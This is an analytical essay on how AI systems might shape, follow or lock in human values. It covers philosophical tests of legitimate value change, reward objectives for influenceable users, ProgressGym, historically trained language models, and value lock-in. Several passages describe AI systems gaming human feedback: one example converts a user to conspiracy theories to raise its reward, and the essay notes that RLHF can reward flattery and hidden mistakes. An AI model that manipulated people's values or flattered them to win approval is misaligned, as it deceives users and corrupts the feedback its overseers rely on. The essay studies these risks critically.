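Ammann offers self-direction as a starting point, not a full account. A developer might try at least five tests that are more specific, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

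**Consent beforehand.** The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some events transformative experiences, because they change people, including their values, in ways they cannot fully imagine in advance. Becoming a parent is the usual example. A childless woman can sign adoption papers, but she cannot know how being a parent will change her. Consent also gives the earlier self power over the later one. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. And nobody consents to their upbringing, which is where most people's first values come from.

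One possible test is that a change in values is legitimate if the person is glad of it later. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is grateful when he learns what the government did. By this test, the manipulation was legitimate. The test can also rule out every option. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh knows that if she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until she thinks it poor and regrets writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not writing it.

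Regret is still useful evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, has a rubric for spotting conversations in which the AI distorted a user's values. One sign is that the user later says the AI talked them into a moral position. This is a sensible way to read transcripts, but it would miss any system that persuaded people so thoroughly that they never complained.

**Sound reasons.** The philosopher Agnes Callard studies aspiration, in which people try to acquire a value they do not yet have. Someone who wants to learn to appreciate fine cooking starts with what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". She cannot give a full reason for the change until she has made it. In Pettigrew's example, Giang thinks joking is a waste of time but wishes he valued it a little more, so he considers seeing more of his friend Gail and letting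 her attitude rub off on him. His values would change without any argument, yet hardly anyone would object.

**Absence of manipulation.** Values can narrow without anyone intending it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this happens when people adopt a metric. A student arrives at university hoping to become wiser, but starts to watch her grade average and focus on what it measures. She stops noticing what it leaves out, including her own curiosity, and eventually she may care only about the grades. Nobody deceived her, and grades are useful for comparing work in different subjects. An assistant that showed Ruth a daily count of completed tasks might similarly narrow her respect for good work.

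**Ability to turn back.** Parents cannot go back to having no children, but that does not make their new values suspect. Nguyen's student could stop checking her grades tomorrow, but she doesn't because the change in her values has removed her reasons for wanting to stop.

Dementia is a hard case for all of these tests. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether carers should follow the past values or the present outlook of a person with advanced dementia. Imagine a woman who was proud of never being idle and now most enjoys dozing in front of the television. She did not choose the change, has no reasons for it and cannot reverse it. But it would be cruel for an assistant to nag her to take up her knitting again. Similarly, an assistant should be willing to find a concert for the woman the cult taught to love jazz.

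Values can deserve some respect even when they come from a change that nobody should have caused. Whether the change was legitimate seems more useful for deciding what an AI may do to people than for deciding whose wishes it should take seriously.

Developers also need to know why people's answers changed before choosing a technique. Keswani and colleagues note that it makes sense to give some answers more weight than others if people have legitimately changed their minds, and to use methods that tolerate noise if their answers are merely erratic.

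### Weighing past, present and future selves

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change would rule out the covert campaign for adoption. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that even this is not enough. His subject is the nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. He imagines two people who are each deciding whether to adopt, and puts numbers on how much they value each life:

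| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First person, now | 12 | 8 |
| First person, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second person, now | 120 | 128 |
| Second person, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Anyone who does not adopt keeps their present values. The second person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so nudging him towards it would pass the double test. But he would go from a life he values at 120 to one he would then value at 12.

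Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, and to give each outcome a weighted average of the values that those selves assign to it. Past selves can count too, though this example leaves them out. If the present self gets three times the weight of the future one, the value of adopting is

first person: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for not adopting

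second person: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for not adopting

Only the first person should adopt. Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after the choice.

The rule handles the second person well, but its result for the first is harder to accept. It permits a government to nudge him into parenthood even though he currently prefers to remain childless. The rule favors adopting unless his present self gets about 97 percent of the total weight, because his future enthusiasm as a parent outweighs nearly everything else. A cult or an AI could exploit this by giving people a boundless love of something such as jazz.

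Pettigrew's view offers some protection against such cases, because people may give less weight to future selves in whom they do not recognise themselves, and none to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. But many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. He thinks a government should not nudge these people unless it has strong evidence of what they would decide, because a powerful actor should not shape people's ends for them. He compares doing so to party propaganda in schools. The same objection would apply to a company whose assistant advises a large part of the population.

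### When the system can change the person who scores it

To train a system to respect legitimate changes in values, a developer has to give it a reward to maximize. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system's actions can change the person whose judgment determines that reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues make the function depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. Someone therefore has to choose which θ to use when evaluating the AI's actions.

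In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximizes the scores Bob gives at each moment, three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy whenever the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible selves and cannot change back. If the AI could keep getting a higher average score from the changed self, changing the person is always optimal over a long enough period, however low the scores are at first.

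Using Bob's initial judgment throughout would prevent the conversion. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the developers measured his preferences, the AI would work to keep him that way, and would convert him again if he recovered. Relying on initial judgments can also make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he hates it once he becomes one. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

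Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every objection the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
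| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as an idealized one | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

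Several of these resemble systems already in use. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF is close to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. The model can therefore score higher by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Instead of asking which influence is legitimate, it permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

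expected score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing, judged by θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it cannot improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. A good language tutor might pass. In Bob's case only inaction passes, and the same would probably be true of most advice about how hard to work. Ruth would now object to an assistant that made her more relaxed, but if she were more relaxed, she would object to one that kept her busy.

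These examples are small and invented, so they prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. They also assume that the AI knows exactly how people would score everything and that it has a clear way to do nothing, which is doubtful for an assistant someone has just asked a question. But even perfect knowledge of the scores would not solve the main problem. If the doses were physiotherapy exercises that Bob hated until he had started them, the scores could be identical, and most people would want the AI to go ahead. Because the two cases can't be told apart by their scores, a developer has to add a judgment about how the change comes about. The five tests were an attempt to supply that judgment.

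Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model and try to say which influence is acceptable. They argue that heavily used systems will inevitably affect what their users want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

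They use "preference" to cover four layers that can conflict. The top layer is short-term wants, such as another hour in bed. The next is practical goals, such as finishing a report, followed by commitments that form part of a person's identity, such as being a reliable colleague, and finally abstract values, such as security or benevolence. All four change over time, and people partly construct them by acting, using tools and answering questions about what they want.

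The model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and their beliefs. At each step, all three depend on what they were before, on the AI's action and on the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames its options. Keeping the last two separate helps to show whether the trained system or its designers caused a change. The AI estimates the person's well-being over the whole period from what they do and say, and tries to improve that well-being, subject to five conditions:

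- **Inner coherence.** The conflict between the four layers, added up over time, must stay below a set limit. An assistant should not help a man earn more for his family in a way that leaves him no time for them.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
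- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Using the conditions together is better than using any one alone, because they cover some of one another's gaps. For example, the case of the man whom the government tricked into adopting would satisfy reflective endorsement, but the change might be large enough to violate bounded influence.

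The mathematics is less convincing than the general idea. Kanwal and Tran intend one part of bounded influence to limit the speed of change, but their formula caps the gap between the person's expected preferences and the baseline at each moment. With a cap of one point on a ten-point scale, an assistant could move Ruth's conviction about idleness by one point overnight, but could never move it by two, however slowly. Her conviction fell by two points when she learned that a week off does not ruin the habit of work. If she would not have learned this without the assistant, the assistant would have to keep it from her. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make her much stricter or much more relaxed could count as having no influence.

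Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch. They leave open how to measure the layers and the conflict between them, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. They give no formula for empowerment, no training method and no experiment, and they do not prove that any policy can meet all five conditions at once. The problem is harder for whole societies because people also influence each other's values. At that level, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, the shape of social networks and differences between people.

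### Whether the rule is also an accident of history

Anyone who decides which changes are legitimate relies on a value that is itself historically contingent. The idea that people should direct their own changes suits readers of John Stuart Mill better than a village where the young take their values from their elders. An assistant that protected self-direction everywhere could entrench one society's ideal, which the third target was meant to prevent.

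Ammann defends the freedom to change one's values partly by appealing to Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and Mill. This will not persuade the villagers, since all three belong to the liberal tradition, whose authority is in question. But a contingent origin counts against a value only if the value lacks other support, and one of Mill's arguments supports this freedom without depending on liberalism. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, and they cannot tell in advance which of their present convictions are mistaken. Anyone who admits this about herself has a reason to keep some way of discovering her mistakes, whatever her values are. The elders may not care about self-direction, but they have probably changed their minds about something, and they would not want a machine to secretly talk their grandchildren out of the village's values.

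This reply supports a thinner rule than Ammann's. An AI should not deceive people about how it is influencing them, cut them off from other views, or make it needlessly hard for them to return to their earlier values. The rule can also apply to itself, so if people came to prefer a different rule after open argument, the AI should adopt that one. But the rule is not neutral, because a community that wants to shelter its members from outside opinions will reject it, and the AI will then have to take a side.

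A rule about process also cannot prevent every bad result. A country's citizens could debate openly for years, without manipulation, and still decide to expel a minority. Kanwal and Tran accept that leaving people's preferences on their existing course is not enough when that course includes discrimination or violence. An AI should refuse to help with the expulsion, even though the change in values might pass all five tests. Developers therefore also need some fixed limits on outcomes, and they will have to choose them using the values of their own time.

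## Training AI systems to follow or predict moral change

Developers who have to choose limits using the values of their own time might look to history for help. A system that had learned how values changed in the past could follow the next change, or even predict it, and researchers have started to build both kinds of system. Following changes can keep a record of current values up to date. Predicting them is riskier, because a system that acts on its forecast treats the values people are likely to hold in the future as the values they ought to hold.

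### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, the first large test of such methods. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and speeches, almost all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, to stand in for the people of the time.

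The researchers summarise a model's values by asking it thousands of multiple-choice questions and condensing the answers into 19 numbers. The questions cover moral dilemmas, such as whether to lie to a professor about a missed assignment, and general outlooks, such as how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe. Two models count as similar if their lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a perfect match scores 1.

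Each of the three tasks takes an AI system through the centuries in order. In the first, the system learns from each century's stand-in and earns up to 8 points for matching it. In the second, it earns up to 45 points for matching later centuries. The third also models the AI system's influence on people. At each step, the researchers train a simulated public on both the next century's answers and the AI system's own answers, then measure how closely the public resembles later centuries, again for up to 45 points.

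In the second and third tasks, a system earns more credit for resembling later centuries than earlier ones. For each century, the test takes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up the results. A system whose similarities to the 19th, 20th and 21st centuries are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3. If the similarities were reversed, each century would contribute 0.9, for a total of 2.7.

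Qiu and colleagues tried two families of methods. Lifelong methods retrain the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolative methods forecast the preferences of a later century and train on the forecast. An answer counts as +1 if a century's stand-in prefers it to the alternative and −1 if not, and the simplest forecast continues in a straight line:

next century = 2 × this century − last century

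If the stand-in for the 18th century accepts slavery (+1) and the one for the 19th rejects it (−1), the forecast for the 20th is −3. The researchers treat this as a strong rejection and put three copies of the comparison into the training data. The more elaborate method draws a curve through three centuries and reads off the value two centuries ahead:

two centuries ahead = 6 × this century − 8 × last century + 3 × the century before that

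If the 18th century accepts slavery and the 19th and 20th both reject it, the forecast for the 22nd century is −6 + 8 + 3 = +5, a strong return to slavery. (The paper's definition and its theorem disagree by one about the order of the curve. These examples follow the theorem.)

The researchers combined each method with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO). They also tried continuing from the previous century's system and starting fresh each time, and the table gives the better of the two results.

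| Method | Following (out of 8) | Predicting (out of 45) | Mutual influence (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Lifelong, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, RLHF | 6.2 | 27.2 | failed |
| Straight line, DPO | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curve, RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | failed |
| Curve, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The best score on the prediction task went to a method that used DPO to follow each century's values without forecasting, which did slightly better than DPO with either kind of forecast. Forecasting helped with RLHF, but it also helped on the following task, where foresight should be useless. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the curve method was simply more stable. The two failures happened because training had damaged the system's general ability to follow instructions.

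Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They tested only the smaller models and compared the methods only with one another. The period models gave similar answers to basic moral questions in every century, so a system that never changed might also have scored well.

A bigger problem is that all the period models started from a modern one. Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on old text. That training cannot be relied on to remove what the model had already learned from the modern internet. Another modern model had also cleaned up the old text first, with instructions to translate it into modern English. When asked how God and the King are related, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" the King is often considered God's appointee. This sounds more like an encyclopedia entry than an answer from a subject of Henry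 III. The researchers acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

### A jury that changes with the public

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, the updating method mentioned earlier, aims only to follow moral change, adjusting to people's values after they have changed.

Developers first collect comparisons of answers from many people and use them to learn a few shared features that people may like or dislike to different degrees. Each person's reward model is then a short list of weights, one for each feature. To score an answer for someone, the system multiplies the value of each feature by that person's weight for it and adds up the results.

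Freedman's demonstration skips the learning step and borrows six components from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One of the questions is whether the state should redistribute wealth. Answer A objects that this takes from the industrious to give to the idle. It rates −2 on equality and +2 on proportionality. Answer B replies that the state should relieve hunger and sickness, and rates +2 on care and +1 on equality. A typical traditionalist of the 16th century has a weight of −1 for equality and 0.8 for proportionality, and so gives Answer A a score of (−1 × −2) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.6. The same calculation for others gives:

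| Simulated person | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalist | 3.6 | 0 |
| 21st-century progressive | −2.0 | 3.6 |
| 21st-century conservative | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When a user asks a question, a language model drafts several answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models often produce near-duplicate answers, which do not split the vote under this rule.

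As values change, developers ask new people a small selection of the original questions. They keep the components and fit only the new people's weights, which takes about 20 comparisons per person in Freedman's illustration. The new people can then serve as jurors without developers having to retrain the language model.

Freedman simulated the annotators from all three periods, the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and chose their typical weights by hand. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true models 91, 86 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. This shows that the method can recover values a researcher has put in. It is not evidence of what people in the 16th century valued, or of how well the method would work on real people, whose choices may not fit six components.

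The juries voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the jury drew equally on the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On gender equality, two of the rules chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer and the other two chose the 20th-century jury's favourite. The mixed jury never chose the 21st-century jury's favourite answer on any question or under any rule.

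A system that kept its old jurors could therefore hold the living to the views of the dead. Freedman's solution is a sliding window, in which jurors serve for a fixed number of periods and then leave. Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury's values can be from the current population's:

gap ≤ error in fitting the jurors' weights + error from having a limited number of jurors + (ω − 1)δ / 2

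Here ω is the number of periods that jurors serve and δ is the most that the population's values can move in one period. If developers recruit jurors every year, the last term is 2δ when jurors serve for five years and 5δ when they serve for eleven. Shorter service keeps the jury up to date but leaves fewer jurors, so the second term tends to grow.

The bound covers only values that the original components can express. Before the 1970s, English had no common term for sexual harassment, and a set of components learned in 1956 might have had none that corresponded to it. In that case, new jurors who cared about it would have had no weight for expressing that concern, and the formula would not have counted the omission as an error. Qiu and colleagues admit a similar weakness in ProgressGym, whose forecasts can strengthen or weaken the answers people already give but cannot produce a new moral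 concept.

### Models trained only on old text

A historical language model might give better evidence about the past than an adapted modern one. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM from scratch on English text from 1700 to 1913. Developers often use a modern model to write the example answers that teach a new model to answer questions, but Luo and colleagues allowed only words that appeared in a passage from before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Talkie, a larger model by other researchers, was trained on English text published before 1931.

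A model trained only on old books can still be poor at speaking for a particular time and place. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. In one, the model must say how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. That historian wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, and that Hindu College opened long before Macaulay's famous memorandum.

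Talkie was the best of the models tested at assigning a high probability to authentic answers. But when models had to write their own answers, Talkie scored only 32.9 on the questions that called for a passage in the right voice, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. Authentic answers average 90 on this scale. The modern models did well partly because they can reason about a period from outside, but they tended to exaggerate its features, filling novels with "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. A developer who used one to find out what Victorians thought of idleness might get an exaggerated account of their work ethic.

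Researchers have begun to record such models' moral views. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences adapted mostly from old opinion polls. Its completions described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful". One sentence, adapted from a 1936 poll, concerned a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. That sentence is about who should do paid work, so even a clear answer would reveal little about whether Talkie's sources considered a free week wasted.

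The study mainly aimed to find out how talking to such a model affects people today. Surveys over many years give little support for the common belief that morality has declined. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and to predict how that model would judge four situations. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much they did about 100 years ago.

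Those who talked to Talkie lowered their average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66. They rated the past 0.80 points above the present before the conversation and 0.07 points below it afterwards. In the other group, the gap in favour of the past barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.54 points. Talkie's users were no more likely than the other group to agree that the conversation had made them reconsider their own values.

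The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change people's view of moral history, at least for a few minutes, but weaker evidence that the new view is more accurate. Participants often asked Talkie about race, homosexuality and the position of women, expecting its answers to shock them, and may then have rated the whole period lower for kindness and honesty. The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind they were talking to. Anyone who hopes to learn the direction of moral progress by asking the public faces the problem that the answers may depend on what people have just been talking to.

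### Later text and missing voices

Keeping later text out of a historical model's training data is difficult. TypewriterLM could give the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, which was five years after the model's supposed cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the likely source to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Library records had given later volumes the date of the first. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a similar problem with a legislative journal that began in 1789.

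Chinese texts are harder still, because many have no date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model whose training data was supposed to stop at 1840. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, but this method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a thorough repair, Liu still found at least four books that appeared to be from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed these problems.

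Researchers can detect leaked facts by asking a model about events after its cutoff. No model could describe more than about one in a thousand later events on Luo and colleagues' strictest measure, though most of the models also recalled few earlier events. Leaked attitudes are much harder to detect. If a model with a 1913 cutoff gave a surprisingly relaxed answer about a week of rest, it might have learned that attitude from a modern preface or from an Edwardian writer who held it. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests could miss social values from after 1913.

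Even a perfectly clean model would learn mainly from people who published. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of the rest is British. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving text over-represents literate people and those with ties to institutions, and they describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved rather than a sample of what people believed.

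This bias would probably make a model trained on text from the 1830s overstate how many people thought idleness shameful, because most of what survives in print about Saint Monday comes from people who disapproved of it. If later text includes more writing by ordinary people, a series of such models could also show the work ethic weakening when only the mix of writers had changed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in ProgressGym, where the mix of sources varies from century to century.

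### Whether a trend shows where values should go

Even if researchers knew exactly what everyone had valued in every century, they would still need a reason to think that values ought to continue in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but their second and third tasks measure progress by resemblance to later centuries, which assumes that later values are better.

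A version of ProgressGym built in 1750 would have used the same formulas. A system trained on European books would probably have scored well for accepting the Atlantic slave trade, which had grown enormously over the previous two centuries. The imaginary dialogue on Slate Star Codex made the same point about empire. If Napoleon had won, a system might now be extrapolating from two centuries of growing support for slavery, with no sign in its data that anything was wrong.

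The argument from a trend must therefore also assume that the process behind the trend tends to improve values. The dialogue is a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who defends something like this assumption. He argues that many societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths. But many of these societies did not change independently, as with abolition, so the trend is weaker evidence than it would be if they had.

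A better defence of learning from history relies on the reasons for a change rather than its direction. Abolitionists published evidence about conditions on slave ships, and former slaves described what their owners had done to them. People who changed their minds after hearing this were better informed than before, which is a reason to respect the change whether or not anyone else followed. A system could look for other cases in which people have not yet heard from those they harm. Qiu and colleagues mention a related alternative to forecasting, in which AI systems help with moral philosophy. But a system that works this way weighs reasons and uses the trend only to decide where to look for them.

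The work ethic shows why a trend in people's values is a poor guide to what is right. A researcher who compared the craftsmen of 1700 with the factory workers of 1850 would see growing respect for regular hours and predict that it would keep growing. Another, using recent surveys to compare people raised in poorer and richer times, would predict a further decline in the belief that people have a duty to work. The two forecasts would lead an assistant to give opposite advice to the user with a free week, and neither gives a reason to think that a week of idleness is right or wrong.

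Forecasts may still be useful as warnings. In 1956, two years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, a good forecaster could have told the Dartmouth scientists that American views on race were likely to change a great deal within the machine's lifetime. That warning would have given the scientists enough reason to treat the question as unsettled and avoid building in their own answer where it would be hard to remove, even if they did not believe the change would be an improvement.

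## How AI could lock in contingent values

Value lock-in is the near-permanent dominance of one set of values. Under lock-in, a good argument could not change what people do, because nobody would hear it or nobody who heard it would be able or willing to act on it. Broad agreement and slow change are easy to confuse with lock-in, but both still allow a good argument to reach people and alter what they do. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, for example, but people are still free to argue about it. Laws against marriage between Black and white people changed slowly, and sixteen American states still had them when the Supreme Court struck them down in 1967.

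Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, define lock-in by predictability. Powerful people and organisations might end up with many different values before lock-in, but only a few of those outcomes remain likely afterwards. William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), partly because it covers rulers who could change their values but never will. He accepts that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting influence. Under this definition, lock-in is neither good nor bad in itself, since a world that discovered the moral truth and kept to it would also count as locked in. The danger is that the contingent values people hold at the time might become permanent.

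### Deliberate entrenchment

Rulers who wanted their values to outlive them have always had to rely on other people. Successors had their own ideas, and judges had to guess how the founders would have treated later inventions such as railways. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental work a human can, would make this reliance unnecessary. An institution could take an AI system that applied its values and store copies of it in many places, using error correction to keep them exact for millions of years. Other AI systems could do the work that officials and soldiers do now.

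The working systems would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might shift their values. The institution could deal with this by consulting an untouched copy of the original. Suppose the owners of the 1956 machine had kept such a copy. When a new question came up, such as whether two men may marry, they could start the copy, tell it only what it needed to know, and follow its ruling. To reduce random errors, they could brief several copies differently and take a majority vote. If one kind of philosophical argument kept leading the copies away from their original views, the owners could forbid it.

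Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, and suggest that almost nobody may want an institution they could not later change. They also assume that people will have learned to align AGI reliably, which has not happened yet.

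Robin Hanson had already objected on Overcoming Bias that a long life does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely too, but it rots. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks immortality is enough to preserve values. It is less effective against the design in *AGI and Lock-In*, because an institution built that way could regularly revive a mind with the original values and ask it whether the institution had strayed from them, which no firm can do with its founder.

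MacAskill argues that AGI could entrench values even without a dictator. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty that neither could later break. People might also become able to choose their children's convictions or make their own unshakeable, and face social pressure to do so. Given that choice, many parents in a mill town of 1830 would have chosen for their children to feel guilty when idle, and those children would probably have chosen the same for theirs. Designed convictions would stop the change that now comes as younger people replace older ones. MacAskill thinks such developments are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, but this is a personal judgment about technologies that do not yet exist.

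### Assistants that hold their users back

An assistant can also slow moral change without anyone intending it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind model people who each have a personal assistant that learns their values. For one person and one assistant, the model comes down to two equations:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

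change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of those values, and E for the values that would suit the user's surroundings best. For example, all three could be positions on a scale of how bad it is to be idle. The user learns from experience, which moves V towards E at a rate *w*. The assistant learns from the user at a rate λ. Because its record is always slightly out of date, its advice pulls the user back towards what she used to think. The strength of this pull is α, which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength", although it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

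If E moves at a steady speed, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × speed of drift

With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 0.2 / 0.005, or 40 times the drift per step, compared with 20 times without any AI influence. The user therefore holds the values that suited her surroundings 40 steps ago instead of 20. The steps have no fixed length and the settings are not based on measurements of real people, so the doubling illustrates the mechanism but does not predict its size.

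In the formula, the lag also depends heavily on how fast the assistant learns. It falls to 24 steps if λ rises to 0.5 and grows to 220 if λ falls to 0.01. An influential assistant does little harm in this model if it quickly notices that its user has changed, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating might make a real system swing back and forth.

The user would have trouble noticing any of this. The gap between her values and the assistant's record of them settles at 10 steps' worth of drift (1/λ), however strong the assistant's influence is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when this gap grows large, and at the default speed of drift it is small enough that they would use the assistant more than 99 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the assistant keeps agreeing with the user while both of them fall behind. Flattery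 would make the trap worse by hiding the gap.

The equations describe slow change more than lock-in. In one simulation, the surroundings shifted suddenly at step 30, and a population with α = 0.5 was still far behind when the run ended at step 150. The paper describes these people as trapped. But with the default values of λ and *w*, the two equations imply that about 37 percent of a user's gap would remain after 120 steps and only about 4 percent after 400. As long as people learn anything from experience, they eventually catch up, though the delay could outlast someone's working life.

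Two extensions of the model are more worrying. In one, laws and institutions partly follow public opinion, so people who change slowly also slow down their surroundings. If institutions followed the public as fast as individuals learn from experience, society would move at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The default amount of AI influence would reduce that fraction from half to a third. In the other, developers give every assistant the same fixed values. Unlike a personal record, which eventually catches up with its user, these values never adjust, so they keep pulling different communities towards the same point.

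The model's most important assumption is that the surroundings determine which values are best. On this assumption, a medieval peasant who obeyed his lord had excellent values, because obedience suited a farming society. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that a strong pull towards older values might protect people when a society starts to abandon human rights. In that case, the 40-step lag would be a benefit.

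This assumption also limits their proposed remedy, in which the assistant reduces its influence whenever the user falls behind her surroundings. To do this, the assistant would have to know which values are best. A more modest remedy is to update the record more often, which only requires the assistant to ask the user what she thinks now.

### Opinions that come back as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that can leave people permanently stuck, which the basic DeepMind equations never do. In the paper's model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's opinions into an answer, and people combine that answer with their own measurements. Their one mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although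 their own opinions went into it.

The outcome depends on λ₁, how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂, how much each person trusts the AI. (These have nothing to do with the learning rate λ in the DeepMind model.) The threshold is

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ = 1

The product on the left-hand side is the factor by which an opinion's weight is multiplied on each round trip through the loop. If it is 0.9, each repetition of the opinion counts for less than the one before, and all the repetitions together never add up to more than ten times the original. New measurements keep arriving, and the group finds the right answer. If the product is 1.1, an early opinion counts more than a hundred times as heavily after 50 round trips, and later measurements hardly matter. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group never settles on the true value, however long people go on measuring. In their simulations,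 the group became very confident of a wrong value.

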